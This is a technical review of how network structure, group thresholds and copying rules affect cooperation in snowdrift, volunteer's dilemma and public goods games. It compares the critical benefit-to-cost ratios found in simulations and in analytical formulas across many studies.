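The words "help" and "hurt" can mislead here because they compare the grid with random meetings in the same game. Contributors on the grid do far better in the snowdrift game than in the prisoner's dilemma, since they need a benefit-to-cost ratio of 1.24 instead of 14. But the snowdrift game keeps some contributors even when players meet at random, so the grid can reduce their number.

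A lone contributor among four idle neighbours shows how this happens. With b = 4 and c = 3, the contributor earns 1 from each of its four games, for a total of 4. Each neighbour earns 4 from its game with the contributor and nothing from its other three. If c is any higher, the neighbours earn more than the contributor, who may then copy one of them. In general, a lone contributor with k neighbours earns more than they do only if k(b − c) is greater than b, which for four neighbours means a b/c above 1.33. Hauert notes that this estimate comes close to the simulated 1.24. In a large random population, any ratio above 1 is enough, because most idle people never meet the rare contributor. On the grid, a contributor compares payoffs with the same people who benefit from its work. This is a local version of the spite effect in small populations.

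Hauert also explains why larger patches do not form. In the snowdrift game, players do best by doing the opposite of their neighbour, so contributors spread in thin branches and filaments, which bring them into contact with more non-contributors than a compact patch would.

### The copying rule can reverse the result

Roca and colleagues find this explanation unconvincing because Nowak and May's prisoner's dilemma lay almost on the border with the snowdrift game. Neither the payoffs nor the equilibria change abruptly at that border, so a mechanism that builds patches of cooperators on one side should not break them up on the other.

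Roca and colleagues point instead to the copying rule. Nowak and May used the copy-the-best rule, as did Killingback and Doebeli, who found in 1996 that a grid raised cooperation in the snowdrift game. Hauert and Doebeli used proportional imitation. When Roca and colleagues ran the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game under both rules, the results changed smoothly from one game to the other. *Evolutionary game theory* (2009), a review, adds that under either rule a grid favours cooperation in both games when the temptation to stay idle is low and inhibits it when the temptation is high.

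A straight boundary between contributors and idle people shows why the rule matters. Suppose everyone has eight neighbours, including the diagonal ones, and again b = 4 and c = 3. A contributor on the boundary has five contributing neighbours and three idle ones, and earns 15.5. An idle person on the boundary has three contributing neighbours and earns 12. If everyone copies the best at the same moment, the whole front row of idle people starts to contribute, and the boundary stays straight as it moves forward.

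Under proportional imitation, only some of the idle people along the boundary switch to contributing, at random, so the boundary becomes ragged, which favours idle people. If one person switches, they have three contributing neighbours and five idle ones, and earn 12.5. The idle people on either side now have four contributing neighbours instead of three and earn 16, more than the newcomer or the contributors on the straight part of the boundary, who earn 15.5. The newcomer may therefore switch back, and some of the older contributors may stop too.

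Other copying rules fall in between. Hauert reports that the damage to cooperation shrinks when neighbours reproduce in proportion to their payoffs, and almost vanishes when neighbours compete to replace a person who dies. Roca and colleagues found little difference between people revising their strategies all at once and one at a time, except in some snowdrift games under the copy-the-best rule.

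Letting people switch to their best reply changes the results more. *Spatial snowdrift game with myopic agents* (Sysi-Aho, Saramäki and colleagues, 2005) simulated 10,000 people on a grid, with either four or eight neighbours each. In each round, anyone who would do better by switching had a 10 per cent chance of doing so. Contributors survived at every benefit-to-cost ratio above 1, because a person with no contributing neighbours always gains by contributing.

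On a grid where each person has eight neighbours, about 70 per cent of people contributed when the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) was 3, and about 30 per cent when it was 1.125. Random pairing would give 80 and 20 per cent. Here the grid lowers cooperation when the ratio is high and raises it when the ratio is low, the reverse of what Hauert and Doebeli found.

Behaviour at very high and very low ratios explains the reversal. Above a ratio of 4.5, a person stays idle only if all eight neighbours contribute. Idle people can then never be neighbours, but anyone surrounded by contributors stops contributing, so between 75 and 89 per cent of people contribute however high the ratio goes. Below a ratio of about 1.07, a person contributes only if no neighbour does. This is the condition for a stable set of shovellers in the best-shot game, and on this grid it means that between 11 and 25 per cent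 of people contribute.

Sysi-Aho and colleagues argue that economists have no reason to assume that people copy strategies with higher payoffs in the way that genes spread through a population. Their own rule is easier for people to follow in one respect, since neighbours can more easily see who is shovelling than who is better off.

### Triangles and rewired links

On a grid, unlike in random meetings, people keep the same few neighbours, and those neighbours may also be neighbours of each other. To separate these two effects, Roca and colleagues compared grids with random networks in which everyone had the same number of neighbours. With four neighbours each, a grid has no triangles of mutual neighbours, and it gave almost the same results as the random network. With six or eight, a grid has about 40 per cent of the possible triangles, and the results differed. In the snowdrift game, these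 clustered grids lowered cooperation more than the random networks did under proportional imitation, and raised it more under copy-the-best.

They then rewired one link in a hundred, which creates shortcuts across the grid but leaves nearly all the triangles. The outcome hardly changed.

Zhong, Zheng and colleagues, in *Networking Effects on Cooperation in Evolutionary Snowdrift Game*, started from a ring of 1,000 people and rewired between none and all of the links. People compared their average payoff per neighbour and used proportional imitation. On the ring without rewiring, idle people vanish if b/c is high enough. For example, when everyone has two neighbours, a single idle person among contributors earns b per game, more than anyone else, so idleness spreads to a neighbour. The two idle people then each earn b from one side and nothing from the other, b/2 on average, while the contributors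 next to them average b − 3c/4. Contributors do better if b/c is above 1.5, and they can then replace both idle people at once.

With k neighbours, the same argument predicts that non-contributors die out above a ratio of (k + 1)/2, or 3.5 for six neighbours. In the simulations, this ratio was about 4 after 10,000 steps and fell only slowly in much longer runs. Contributors with six neighbours died out below a ratio of about 1.2. Between these two ratios, contributors and non-contributors coexisted, and over most of that range there were fewer contributors than in a well-mixed population.

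Rewiring brought the results closer to those of random meetings, and contributors became more common than on the original ring for most ratios. Zhong and colleagues attribute the change to the growing spread in how many neighbours people have and rule out clustering, but their rewiring alters both at once. Roca and colleagues tested clustering better because they held the number of neighbours fixed. They found that triangles lower cooperation under this copying rule. Since rewiring destroys triangles, it would be expected to raise cooperation, as Zhong and colleagues saw.

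### Groups that share the work

Santos, Santos and Pacheco (2012), in *Collective Evolutionary Dynamics and Spatial Reciprocity under the N-Person Snowdrift Game*, simulated groups rather than pairs. They linked 1,000 people in a regular pattern with four neighbours each, so that everyone played in five groups of five. One contributor was enough to give everyone in the group the benefit b = 1, and contributors split the cost c. People revised their strategies by the Fermi rule with β = 1. Each result is an average over 1,000 runs of more than 100,000 rounds.

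When the benefit-to-cost ratio was above about 3.3, the network produced more contributors than random groups, and usually everyone ended up contributing. Below that ratio, most network runs ended with nobody contributing. In random groups, the share contributing fell gradually with the ratio, from about 51 per cent at 6.7 to 39 per cent at 3.3 and 26 per cent at 2.

A ring where each house is linked to the two nearest houses on either side helps explain the abrupt switch. Where a row of digging houses meets a row of idle ones, the last digging house belongs to groups with five, four, three, two and one diggers. It gets b in all five groups and contributes c/5 + c/4 + c/3 + c/2 + c, about 2.28c. The first idle house belongs to groups with four, three, two, one and no diggers, so it gets 4b and contributes nothing. The digger does better if b/c is above 2.28. The same comparison applies wherever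 two such rows meet, so digging tends either to spread everywhere or to retreat everywhere.

A house that digs alone is worse off. It earns 5(b − c), while its next-door neighbour shares four of its five groups and earns 4b, so the digger earns more only if b/c is above 5. The simulated switch at 3.3 lies between these two figures. On a network with the same number of neighbours but no triangles, next-door neighbours share only two groups, so the lone digger earns more if b/c is above 1.67.

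Santos and colleagues also followed the population over time at b/c = 6.7. When 1 per cent of the population contributed at the start, the share of contributors rose immediately. When 70 per cent did, which is more than random groups would sustain, the share fell at first and then climbed towards 100 per cent. As it fell, contributors without contributing neighbours disappeared, and those who remained were in patches that could grow.

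Marta Santos's doctoral thesis, *Evolutionary Dynamics of Collective Action in Structured Populations* (2012), extended this work by comparing the ring with a random network in which everyone still had four neighbours. As the benefit-to-cost ratio fell, the share of contributors declined smoothly on the random network but switched suddenly on the ring. The starting arrangement also mattered. At a ratio of 1.43, contributors scattered at random began to decline from any starting share. If each contributor started with at least one contributing neighbour, their numbers grew from low shares and settled at a stable mixture.

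### When some people have many more neighbours

Real networks contain a few people with very many links. Santos built such networks by adding people one at a time and preferentially linking each newcomer to people who already had many links. People still had four neighbours on average.

A star network shows how a well-connected person can spread either contribution or idleness in this model. Take a hub with ten neighbours who have no other links, with b = 4 and c = 2. If only the hub contributes, it earns 2 in each of its eleven groups, 22 in total, while each leaf plays in two groups and earns 8. The leaves copy the hub because it earns more, and each one that does so raises the hub's earnings by sharing its costs. If instead the hub is idle and the leaves contribute, the hub earns 44 and each leaf 5.8. The leaves again copy the hub, and once they have all stopped contributing, the hub earns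 nothing.

When people chose best replies, hubs tended to leave the work to others. Here a hub that contributes can be copied by its neighbours, but only because people compare total payoffs. If they compared averages per group, the contributing hub's 2 would be less than the leaf's 4, and nobody would copy it. Zhong and colleagues used averages and warn that totals give differences in the number of neighbours a much larger effect.

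Santos tested the effect at a ratio of 1.11 by varying where contributors started in the network. When they started in random positions or mostly in positions with few links, contributing declined from any starting share. With a mild bias towards well-connected positions, contributing grew only if the starting share was above about 25 per cent. With a stronger bias, it grew from any starting share.

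When one contributor was enough, the unequal networks had two stable outcomes. If the best-connected people did not contribute, a few contributors survived around people with middling numbers of links. If the best-connected people contributed, so did nearly everyone else, apart from some free-riders at the edges. *Dynamics of N-person snowdrift games in structured populations* (2012), which Marta Santos wrote with Pinheiro and her two earlier co-authors, draws the same contrast between equal networks, which resemble random groups, and unequal ones, which can settle in several different states.

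In these simulations, contributors make a separate contribution to every group they belong to. Santos found that in the linear public goods game, contributions rise steeply if each person instead divides one fixed amount of effort among all their groups.

### Thresholds on a network

Santos raised the number of contributors needed from one to four on the random network where each player had four neighbours, while keeping the job's total cost the same. Higher thresholds raised the share of contributors, as they do in random groups. At b/c = 1.67, the network lowered the tipping point, so fewer initial contributors were needed. At the higher thresholds, it also raised the stable share of contributors.

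Mikkelsen and Bach reached a more pessimistic conclusion with a fixed cost and, in most runs, a threshold of two. They simulated 300 people in five settings: random groups, a random network, a ring with only short links, a ring with a few long links added, and an irregular network built to resemble real friendships. Each person has a probability of contributing. Rather than copying anyone, they compare the average earnings of contributors and non-contributors in their groups and shift their probability slightly towards whichever did better.

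The critical ratio here is the b/c below which the average number of contributors per group falls under a tenth of the threshold. Most networks had a higher critical ratio than random groups did. The ring with only short links, where neighbours overlap most, had the highest.

Larger neighbourhoods also needed a higher benefit-to-cost ratio. For a threshold of two, the required ratio levels off at 2.72 in the formula for random groups, but in simulations on random networks it kept rising as people gained neighbours. Mikkelsen and Bach attribute this to chance. In the stable mixture, the number of contributors varies from group to group, and chance can push the population below its tipping point. When nobody contributes, there is no such variation, so chance cannot bring contributing back.

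Because chance matters more in small populations, they gave each network an effective population size, which is the size of a randomly mixing population with the same critical ratio. A clustered network of 300 people behaved like a much smaller mixed population, because each person's experience kept coming from the same few people.

They could roughly predict the effective size with an index, which counts a person's neighbours and neighbours' neighbours and divides by one plus the clustering. If everyone has six neighbours, a person on a ring with short links reaches 12 others in two steps and the clustering is 0.6, so the index is 7.5. On a random network, a person reaches up to 36 others and the clustering is close to zero, so the index is close to 36. Across their networks, the index had a correlation of 0.7 with the measured effective size. On the friendship-like networks, differences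 in group size mattered more than clustering.

Mikkelsen and Bach cite the 2012 article on the snowdrift game as support because it also shows the cooperative mixture becoming less stable on a network. According to the article's summary, though, equal networks improve the chances of reaching stable cooperation. Both readings fit the figures in Santos's thesis. With a threshold of two, contributors on the random network die out at benefit-to-cost ratios that would still sustain them in random groups. Where they survive on the network, fewer initial contributors are needed for cooperation to take hold. A network can therefore both raise the critical ratio and lower the tipping point.

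### Critical mass on a grid

Szolnoki and Perc (2010), in *Impact of critical mass on the evolution of cooperation*, found that a threshold can make cooperation on a grid much stronger. They adapted the linear public goods game so that every member receives a benefit equal to the synergy factor r if the group reaches the threshold, and nothing otherwise. Each contributor pays a fixed cost of 1 either way, so r equals b/c. They kept r divided by group size constant when they compared groups, so b/c rose with group size, from 3 for groups of five to 15 for groups of 25.

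The simulations used grids of 10,000 to a million people, half of them contributors at the start, who revised their strategies by the Fermi rule. In the linear game on the same grid, contributors in groups of five die out when r is below 3.5. With a threshold of one, a small share of contributors survived at far lower values of r. At moderate values of r, an intermediate threshold produced the most contributors regardless of group size, on both square and triangular grids.

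In simulated groups of 25, the outcome depends on the threshold, the number of contributors a group needs to succeed. When the threshold is two, nearly every contributor belongs to a successful group but gains little from having other contributors nearby, so contributors stay scattered among a majority of free-riders. When it is 22, hardly any neighbourhood reaches it by chance, and contributors vanish within about 100 rounds. When it is 17, contributors at first disappear from most of the grid, but a few neighbourhoods happen to start above the threshold. Contributors there earn so much more than the free-riders around them that they spread over nearly the whole grid.

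Szolnoki and Perc contrast the grid, where an intermediate threshold works best, with random groups, where Souza and colleagues found that a higher threshold means a higher stable share of contributors. But a higher threshold also raises the tipping point, which weakens the contrast. In random groups of 25 at the same ratio of 15, a threshold of 16 has a tipping point of 49 per cent, so a population that starts with half its members contributing climbs to 75 per cent. At a threshold of 17 the tipping point is 53 per cent, and the same population ends with no contributors. An intermediate threshold is therefore best in random groups as well, if half the people contribute at the start. On the grid, cooperation recovers even at 17, because some patches have enough contributors although the population average is too low.

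This mechanism sustains cooperation only when people copy their neighbours. Successful clusters of contributors spread because people at the edge see that their contributing neighbours are better off and imitate them. In Mikkelsen and Bach's model, each person instead adjusts their own odds of contributing, and the network mainly gives them less and noisier experience to learn from.

### Choosing partners

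All of these networks are fixed, but real people can stop dealing with a neighbour who never helps. *Edge Games* (2025) adds partner choice to public goods games with and without a threshold. In its baseline network of 100 people with eight links each, the synergy factor determines the share of contributors, and a fixed cost of contributing only rescales the payoffs. The paper also uses the population's average payoff to distinguish moderate from excessive cooperation. In an all-or-nothing job, that average falls when more people contribute than the job needs.

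## How high must the benefit-to-cost ratio be on a given network?

On a large random network where everyone has four neighbours, the volunteer's dilemma favours contributors once the benefit is about 4.5 times one contributor's cost. In random groups of five, the benefit must be 5 times the cost. Both ratios come from formulas, not simulations, and they use "favours" in a narrow sense that a population can meet even when most people don't contribute.

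### Weak selection and two tests

Assuming weak selection, in which payoffs only slightly affect who copies whom, keeps the mathematics manageable because small effects can be added together. In *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs*, Wang, Perc and Szolnoki (2024) justify the assumption by noting that many things besides the game influence whom people imitate.

Most of the formulas also assume a copying rule that biologists call death-birth. At each step a randomly chosen person takes up a neighbour's habit, and their own payoff does not affect the choice. *Evolutionary Games of Multiplayer Cooperation on Graphs* (Peña, Wu and colleagues, 2016) makes the chance of copying a given neighbour proportional to 1 − w + w × payoff, where w is the strength of selection. If a person has two neighbours, one who earned 3 and one who earned 2, they copy the higher earner 60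 per cent of the time at w = 1 but only 50.2 per cent at w = 0.01.

A finite population that only copies ends up with a single habit. The fixation probability is the chance that a habit which starts with one person is the one that takes over. If payoffs had no influence, it would be 1/Z in a population of Z people, or 1 per cent among 100. Theorists use two tests based on it:

- The better-than-chance test asks whether a lone contributor's habit takes over with a probability above 1/Z.
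- The head-to-head test asks whether a lone contributor among idle people is more likely to take over than a lone idle person among contributors.

A lone contributor may have little chance of taking over even if the network passes either test. *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact formula for the two-person snowdrift game when everyone is linked to everyone else. With 100 people, b = 4, c = 2 and a selection strength of 0.001, a lone contributor takes over with a probability of about 1.05 per cent, compared with 1 per cent by chance.

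Passing these tests also differs from persisting in a stable mixture under replicator dynamics. In random groups of five playing the volunteer's dilemma, some contributors persist at any b/c above 1, where c is one contributor's cost. Contributors pass the better-than-chance test only above 3 and the head-to-head test only above 5. At those two ratios, the stable mixture contains 24 and 33 per cent contributors. The head-to-head test is stricter than the condition for survival because it averages the gain from contributing over every possible share of contributors, including high shares at which an extra contributor is useless.

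### The rule for pairs

In 2006 Ohtsuki, Hauert, Lieberman and Nowak published a simple rule for the donation game, in which a contributor pays c for each neighbour and gives that neighbour b. On a large network where everyone has k neighbours and copies by the death-birth rule, contributors pass both tests if

b/c > k.

Sheng, McAvoy and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks*, explain the rule by counting neighbours. When a person is about to copy either a contributing neighbour or an idle one, both neighbours receive the same amount from that person. Because people copy their neighbours, contributors tend to be near other contributors. Among their k − 1 other neighbours, the contributor has on average exactly one more contributor than the idle person has. That extra contributor provides b, while contributing to k neighbours costs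 kc, so the contributor earns more if b is above kc.

The required ratio is higher in a small population. On a network where every position is alike, it is k(Z − 2)/(Z − 2k) for Z people with k neighbours each, or 4.26 when Z = 100 and k = 4. If everyone is linked to at least half the population, no ratio is high enough.

The copying rule matters as much as the network. Under pairwise comparison, usually in the form of the Fermi rule, a contributor competes with an idle neighbour. The contributor has one more contributor among their other neighbours than the idle person does, but the idle person receives b from the contributor. These benefits cancel, so the contributor's payoff is kc lower at any benefit-to-cost ratio. Wang and colleagues note that people compete with their neighbours under pairwise comparison and with their neighbours' neighbours under death-birth.

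The snowdrift game between pairs is much easier to sustain, because a contributor benefits from their own work. In the head-to-head test, a network gives weight k + 1 to meetings between people with the same habit and k − 1 to mixed meetings. With four neighbours and a shared cost, the condition is

5(b − c/2) + 3(b − c) > 3b,

which gives b/c above 1.1, where c is the cost of the whole job. In random pairs the figure is 1.5. For the better-than-chance test, the general condition of Sheng and colleagues gives about 1.01 on the same network, against 1.25 in random pairs.

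### From pairs to groups

A group game needs more weights, because payoffs depend on how many of the others contribute. Peña and colleagues let each person play one game with all k neighbours. Write A₀, A₁ and so on for a contributor's payoff when none, one or more of the neighbours contribute, and B₀, B₁ and so on for a non-contributor's. Contributors pass the head-to-head test if

s₀(A₀ − B_k) + s₁(A₁ − B_(k−1)) + … + s_k(A_k − B₀) > 0.

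Each bracket compares a contributor with a non-contributor in the mirror-image group, where every contributor has become a non-contributor and vice versa. The weights s, called structure coefficients, add up to 1. They depend on the network and the copying rule but not on the game. In random groups from a large population, all the weights are equal. On a random network where everyone has four neighbours, they are about 0.05, 0.16, 0.26, 0.31 and 0.22, which gives more weight to groups in which people resemble those around them.

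On a large ring where each house has two neighbours, the weights are 0, 1/2 and 1/2. To see why, suppose four houses in a row are A, B, C and D. A and B dig, as do the houses beyond A, while C and D stay in, as do the houses beyond D. The border between diggers and idle houses can move only when B or C revises. B copies A or C, and C copies B or D. Digging tends to spread if A's payoff lead over C plus B's payoff lead over D is positive.

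With a fixed cost, A and B each earn b − c, C earns b because B digs, and D earns nothing. Digging spreads if 2(b − c) > b, so the critical b/c is 2. With a shared cost, A splits the work three ways and earns b − c/3, while B splits it two ways and earns b − c/2. The condition becomes 2b − 5c/6 > b, which gives a critical ratio of 5/6.

In random groups, contributing could last at a ratio below 1 only if several people had to help. On the ring, it can spread at such a ratio even though one contributor is enough. With b = 5.5 and c = 6, a house that dug alone would lose 0.5, but diggers next to the border always share the work. A earns 3.5, B 2.5, C 5.5 and D nothing, so A trails C by 2 but B leads D by 2.5. The first digger does start at a loss, but under weak selection this is a small disadvantage in one of many steps. On a ring of 100 houses, it raises the critical ratio only from 0.83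 to 0.85.

For three or more neighbours, Peña and colleagues use an approximation that treats the network as if it had no loops. For the fixed-cost volunteer's dilemma it gives

b/c > k(k + 1)(k − 2) / [(k − 1)² − (k − 1)^(1−k)].

The table compares the results with random groups of k + 1. In the shared-cost columns, c is the cost of the whole job.

| Neighbours k | Fixed cost: random groups | Fixed cost: network | Shared cost: random groups | Shared cost: network |
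|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1.83 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 4 | 3.2 | 2.08 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 5 | 4.46 | 2.28 | 1.50 |

With a fixed cost, the network's advantage fades as people gain neighbours. With eight neighbours the figures are 8.8 and 9.

Most simulations also let people play in the groups that their neighbours host. On the ring, this leaves the fixed-cost ratio at 2 but raises the shared-cost ratio from 5/6 to 1.

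### When several people must help

Peña and colleagues work through examples with a threshold of one, but their condition covers any threshold. In random groups of five with a fixed cost, the head-to-head ratio is 5 whatever the threshold, because a person is pivotal at exactly one of the five possible numbers of other contributors, and all five numbers count equally.

On a random network the threshold does matter. With four neighbours each, and each contributor paying c whether or not the job gets done, the weights give these critical ratios:

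| Threshold M | Random groups | Random network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4.46 |
| 2 | 5 | 2.07 |
| 3 | 5 | 1.71 |
| 4 | 5 | 2.07 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.46 |

On a network, cooperation is easiest with a middle threshold, whereas De Jaegher found this threshold the hardest when asking whether contributors can survive in random groups. Contributors on a network mostly have contributing neighbours, and idle people mostly have idle ones. A job that needs three of five people therefore usually succeeds around contributors and fails around idle people, so the benefit goes mainly to contributors. If one contributor is enough, idle people near the border also benefit. If all five must help, one idle neighbour makes the job fail for the contributors. A large ring shows the same pattern, with required ratios of 2, 1 and 2 for thresholds of one, two and three, compared with 3 in random groups.

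### Where triangles break the formula

Peña and colleagues tested their approximation by simulating populations of 100 and 500 people at w = 0.01, estimating each fixation probability from ten million runs. They used random networks, rings on which each person was linked to several people on either side, and grids with four, six and eight neighbours.

The formula predicted the critical ratio well on random networks but underestimated it on the grids and on rings with four or more neighbours. In the fixed-cost game, rings and grids with six or more neighbours needed a higher ratio than random groups did, so these networks made contributing harder even under the copying rule and weak selection most favourable to it.

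A likely reason is that two people who compete under the death-birth rule are both neighbours of the person who is revising. On a clustered network, unlike one without triangles, they are often also neighbours of each other, so the idle person benefits from the contributor they are competing with. This does not change the critical ratio for donation games if every position in the network is alike, but it changes the result for the volunteer's dilemma because a second contributor in the same group adds nothing.

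### How many people contribute

The two tests compare the prospects of habits but do not give the share of people who contribute. *Evolutionary dynamics of general group interactions in structured populations* (Li, Broom and colleagues, 2016) derives an equation for that share on large networks without triangles. The equation covers any group game with two strategies in which each person plays in k + 1 groups, under the death-birth rule. Wang and colleagues extended such equations to any number of strategies and to pairwise comparison.

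Take the volunteer's dilemma with four neighbours under pairwise comparison, and consider a contributor next to an idle person. The contributor gets b in five groups and pays c in each. The idle person is sure of b in two groups, the one they host and the one the contributor hosts. In each of their other three groups, they get nothing if the host and the host's three other neighbours are all idle. If q is the chance that an idle person's neighbour is idle, this happens with probability q⁴. The contributor therefore earns more if

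3 × q⁴ × b > 5c.

If a share x of the population contributes, q equals (1 + 2(1 − x))/3. It never falls below one third, however rare idle people become, because neighbours copy one another. Under the death-birth rule the right-hand side is 4c instead of 5c. The idle person's rival is then two steps away and no longer guarantees the benefit in the group that the idle person hosts. In random groups the condition is (1 − x)⁴ × b > c. The share of contributors settles where the two sides are equal:

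| b/c (c is one contributor's cost) | Random groups | Network, death-birth | Network, pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 16% | 14% | 7% |
| 5 | 33% | 42% | 36% |
| 10 | 44% | 59% | 54% |

These figures have the same pattern as most simulations. In both, the network hurts rare contributors because they compete with people who benefit from their work. When contributors are common, the network keeps the few idle people next to each other, where they benefit less from others' work. The network starts to help at a ratio of about 2.2 under death-birth updating and 3.9 under pairwise comparison.

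Li and colleagues applied their equation to a task that needs every member of the group. Universal contribution can last in random groups whenever b/c is above 1, but on the network b/c must exceed (N − 1)/(N − 2), which is 1.33 for groups of five. One idle person makes the task fail in every group they belong to. The threshold is higher on the network because the idle person's rivals belong to some of the same groups and lose the benefit too, whereas rivals in a large random population lose almost nothing.

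The network also changes the tipping point, which is the share of people who must contribute at the start for contribution to spread. At b/c = 1.5 it is 96 per cent on the network and 90 per cent in random groups, while at b/c = 4 it is 64 and 71 per cent. Once b/c exceeds (N − 1)(N − 2)^(N−2), or 108 for groups of five, contributors on the network can spread even from very small numbers, which they can never do in random groups.

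A model with more than two strategies can include people who contribute and also punish those who do not. Four neighbours with three possible strategies can form 15 combinations, and the equations of Wang and colleagues cover them all. Their worked example is a linear public goods game with punishment, not a threshold game. In a well-mixed population, costly punishment fails because people who contribute without punishing do better than the punishers. On a network, punishment above a critical strength either eliminates non-contributors or leads to a cycle in which the strategies replace one another in turn.

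*Evolutionary dynamics of continuous public goods games in structured populations* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies games in which people can vary their effort and the benefit curve is S-shaped. Under the death-birth rule, the paper's network has the same effect as multiplying b/c by 1 + 2/N, where N is the group size, or by 1.4 for groups of five. In one setting with a fairly steep curve, effort can persist in random groups only if b/c is above 0.8, where c is the cost of one person's full effort, but 0.57 is enough on the network.

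Above that level, the outcome depends on where the benefit curve is steep. If the benefit rises steeply after little total effort, everyone settles at one intermediate level of effort. If it rises steeply in the middle, there is a stable level of effort and a tipping point below it. If it rises steeply only near full effort, there is only a tipping point, and people end up doing everything or nothing.

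### Networks with hubs

The results so far assume that everyone has the same number of neighbours. Wang and Su (2024), in *Spatial public goods games on any population structure*, used the better-than-chance test to derive the critical synergy factor of the linear public goods game for any network. This game has no threshold, so their results apply to shared snow only to the extent that each extra digger adds the same benefit.

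On a large star, the critical factor r is 4 under all the common copying rules. Under the death-birth rule, a leaf can copy only the hub, so the leaves compete only when the hub revises. A contributing leaf puts 1 unit into each of two groups, its own and the hub's. It gets back r/2 in its own group, which it shares only with the hub. All the leaves get the same amount from the hub's group, so contributing leaves do better than the others if r/2 is above 2, meaning r is above 4. In the donation game, no benefit-to-cost ratio is high enough on a star, because contributors get nothing back from their own contributions.

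Linking the hubs of two large stars lowers the critical factor to 2.67 under pairwise comparison and 1.82 under death-birth updating. People copy each other under both rules, so the link lets a successful strategy spread from one star to the other. In the best-shot game, where people choose best replies instead, the same link removed the best equilibrium.

Triangles have the opposite effect in the linear game, where they lower the critical factor. Under death-birth, the critical factor is 5.79 on a grid with eight neighbours, while the formula (k + 1)²/(k + 3) gives 7.36 for a network with eight neighbours and no triangles. Every contribution in the linear game adds to the pool, so contributors lose nothing by being close together. Under pairwise comparison, clustering made little difference.

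The pairwise snowdrift game needs only a low ratio on all the networks that Zhang and colleagues examined. Their method gives the critical ratio for any network under either test. The figures below are for the better-than-chance test on very large networks, where c is the cost of the whole job in the snowdrift column and one contributor's cost in the donation column.

| Network | Snowdrift game | Donation game |
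|---|---|---|
| Everyone linked to everyone | 1.25 | no ratio is enough |
| Ceiling fan (a star whose leaves have links in pairs) | 1.13 | 8 |
| Two stars with linked hubs | 0.89 | 2.5 |

If the job becomes more valuable after both people contribute, contributing becomes easier in the donation game, but the critical value of the higher benefit rises in the snowdrift game. On the ceiling fan, the critical ratio rises from 1.13 to 1.52 if the benefit is larger by c after joint work. This is because the snowdrift game relies on a person being willing to dig alone, and a lone digger gets only the smaller benefit. Under the head-to-head test, the change in value makes no difference.

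### Groups that are not neighbourhoods

In all the group models so far, a person and their neighbours form a group, but real groups can be different. A person might share a drive with two people next door and a car park with two colleagues. A hypergraph represents such cases by listing the groups, each of which can be any set of people.

*Evolutionary game dynamics for higher-order interactions* (Guo, Meng and Li, 2025) compares three ways of organizing the same contacts, using linear games without a threshold, the death-birth rule and the better-than-chance test. Here b is the total value that one contribution creates, and c is its cost. If each person belongs to d groups of g people, contributors pass the test when b/c exceeds dg/(d + 1). For a person in two groups of three, who has four neighbours, the required ratio is 2. It is 4 if the same person plays donation games with each neighbour,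 and 3.57 if everyone plays in neighbourhood groups of five.

The authors conclude that hypergraphs are the most favourable arrangement, but much of their advantage comes from group size. In random groups the critical ratio of the linear game equals the group size, so it is 3 for groups of three and 5 for groups of five. Compared with these values, the hypergraph lowers the ratio by 33 per cent and the neighbourhood groups by 29 per cent.

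Sheng and colleagues allow each further contributor to add more or less than the one before. The first contributor adds b in total, the second adds δb, the third adds δ²b, and the group divides the sum equally. For groups of two, when each person belongs to h groups, the critical ratio is

b/c = 6h² / [(h + 1)(h(δ + 2) + δ − 1)].

For groups of three it is

b/c = 36h²(2h − 1) / [(h + 1)(δ²(4h² + 3) + δ(8h² − 6) + 3(2h − 1)²)].

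At δ = 1 both formulas reduce to the rule of Guo and colleagues. At δ = 0 only the first contributor matters, which is the volunteer's dilemma with a benefit of b/2 or b/3 for each member. No value of δ produces a threshold of more than one contributor, but the formulas come from a general condition for three-person games that does cover such thresholds. If the cost is fixed and b now means each member's gain, the critical ratios for groups of three are as follows.

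| People needed | Each person in two groups | Each person in four groups | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.78 | 1.83 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.85 | 2.20 | 3 |
| 3 | 2.53 | 4.01 | 6 |

Belonging to a few fixed groups helps most when the job needs several people. These figures are for the better-than-chance test, which starts with a single contributor. That person cannot complete a three-person job alone, so it matters a great deal that the first people to copy them are in the same group. Sheng and colleagues' formulas for the linear and donation games closely matched their simulations of 95 people.

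*Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games* (Llabrés, Sadekar and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of benefit but measured the long-run share of contributors under pairwise comparison. It mixed groups of two, in which a second contributor added less than the first, with groups of three, in which each extra contributor added more. When everyone belonged to the same number of groups, the results were close to those of random groups. When a few people belonged to very many groups, contributors did better. In that case, with 5 per cent of people contributing at first, universal contribution needed a much lower benefit-to-cost ratio if they were the best-connected people than if they were the least connected.

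### Why formulas and simulations disagree

Much of the disagreement over whether networks help cooperation comes from studies using different copying rules. On the large ring, where each house plays in three groups, the critical ratio for the head-to-head test under the death-birth rule is 2 with a fixed cost and 1 with a shared cost. Under pairwise comparison, the ratios are 3 and 1.83, the same as for random groups of three. On a random network with four neighbours, pairwise comparison gives 5.6 for the fixed-cost game, higher than the 5 for random groups. Llabrés and colleagues also attribute the match between their regular hypergraphs and random groups to pairwise comparison. The formulas most favourable to networks assume death-birth, whereas Santos and colleagues and many others who ran simulations used pairwise comparison.

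People may also copy whatever is common in their group, regardless of payoffs. Sheng and colleagues show that such conformity raises the critical ratio and that a preference for novelty lowers it.

Clustering also affects the required ratio, and the direction depends on the game. Under death-birth updating, triangles in the network make cooperation harder in the volunteer's dilemma and easier in the linear game, so a result for one game on a grid does not carry over to the other. Most formulas for groups built from neighbours ignore triangles, but the grids with six or eight neighbours used in simulations contain many of them.

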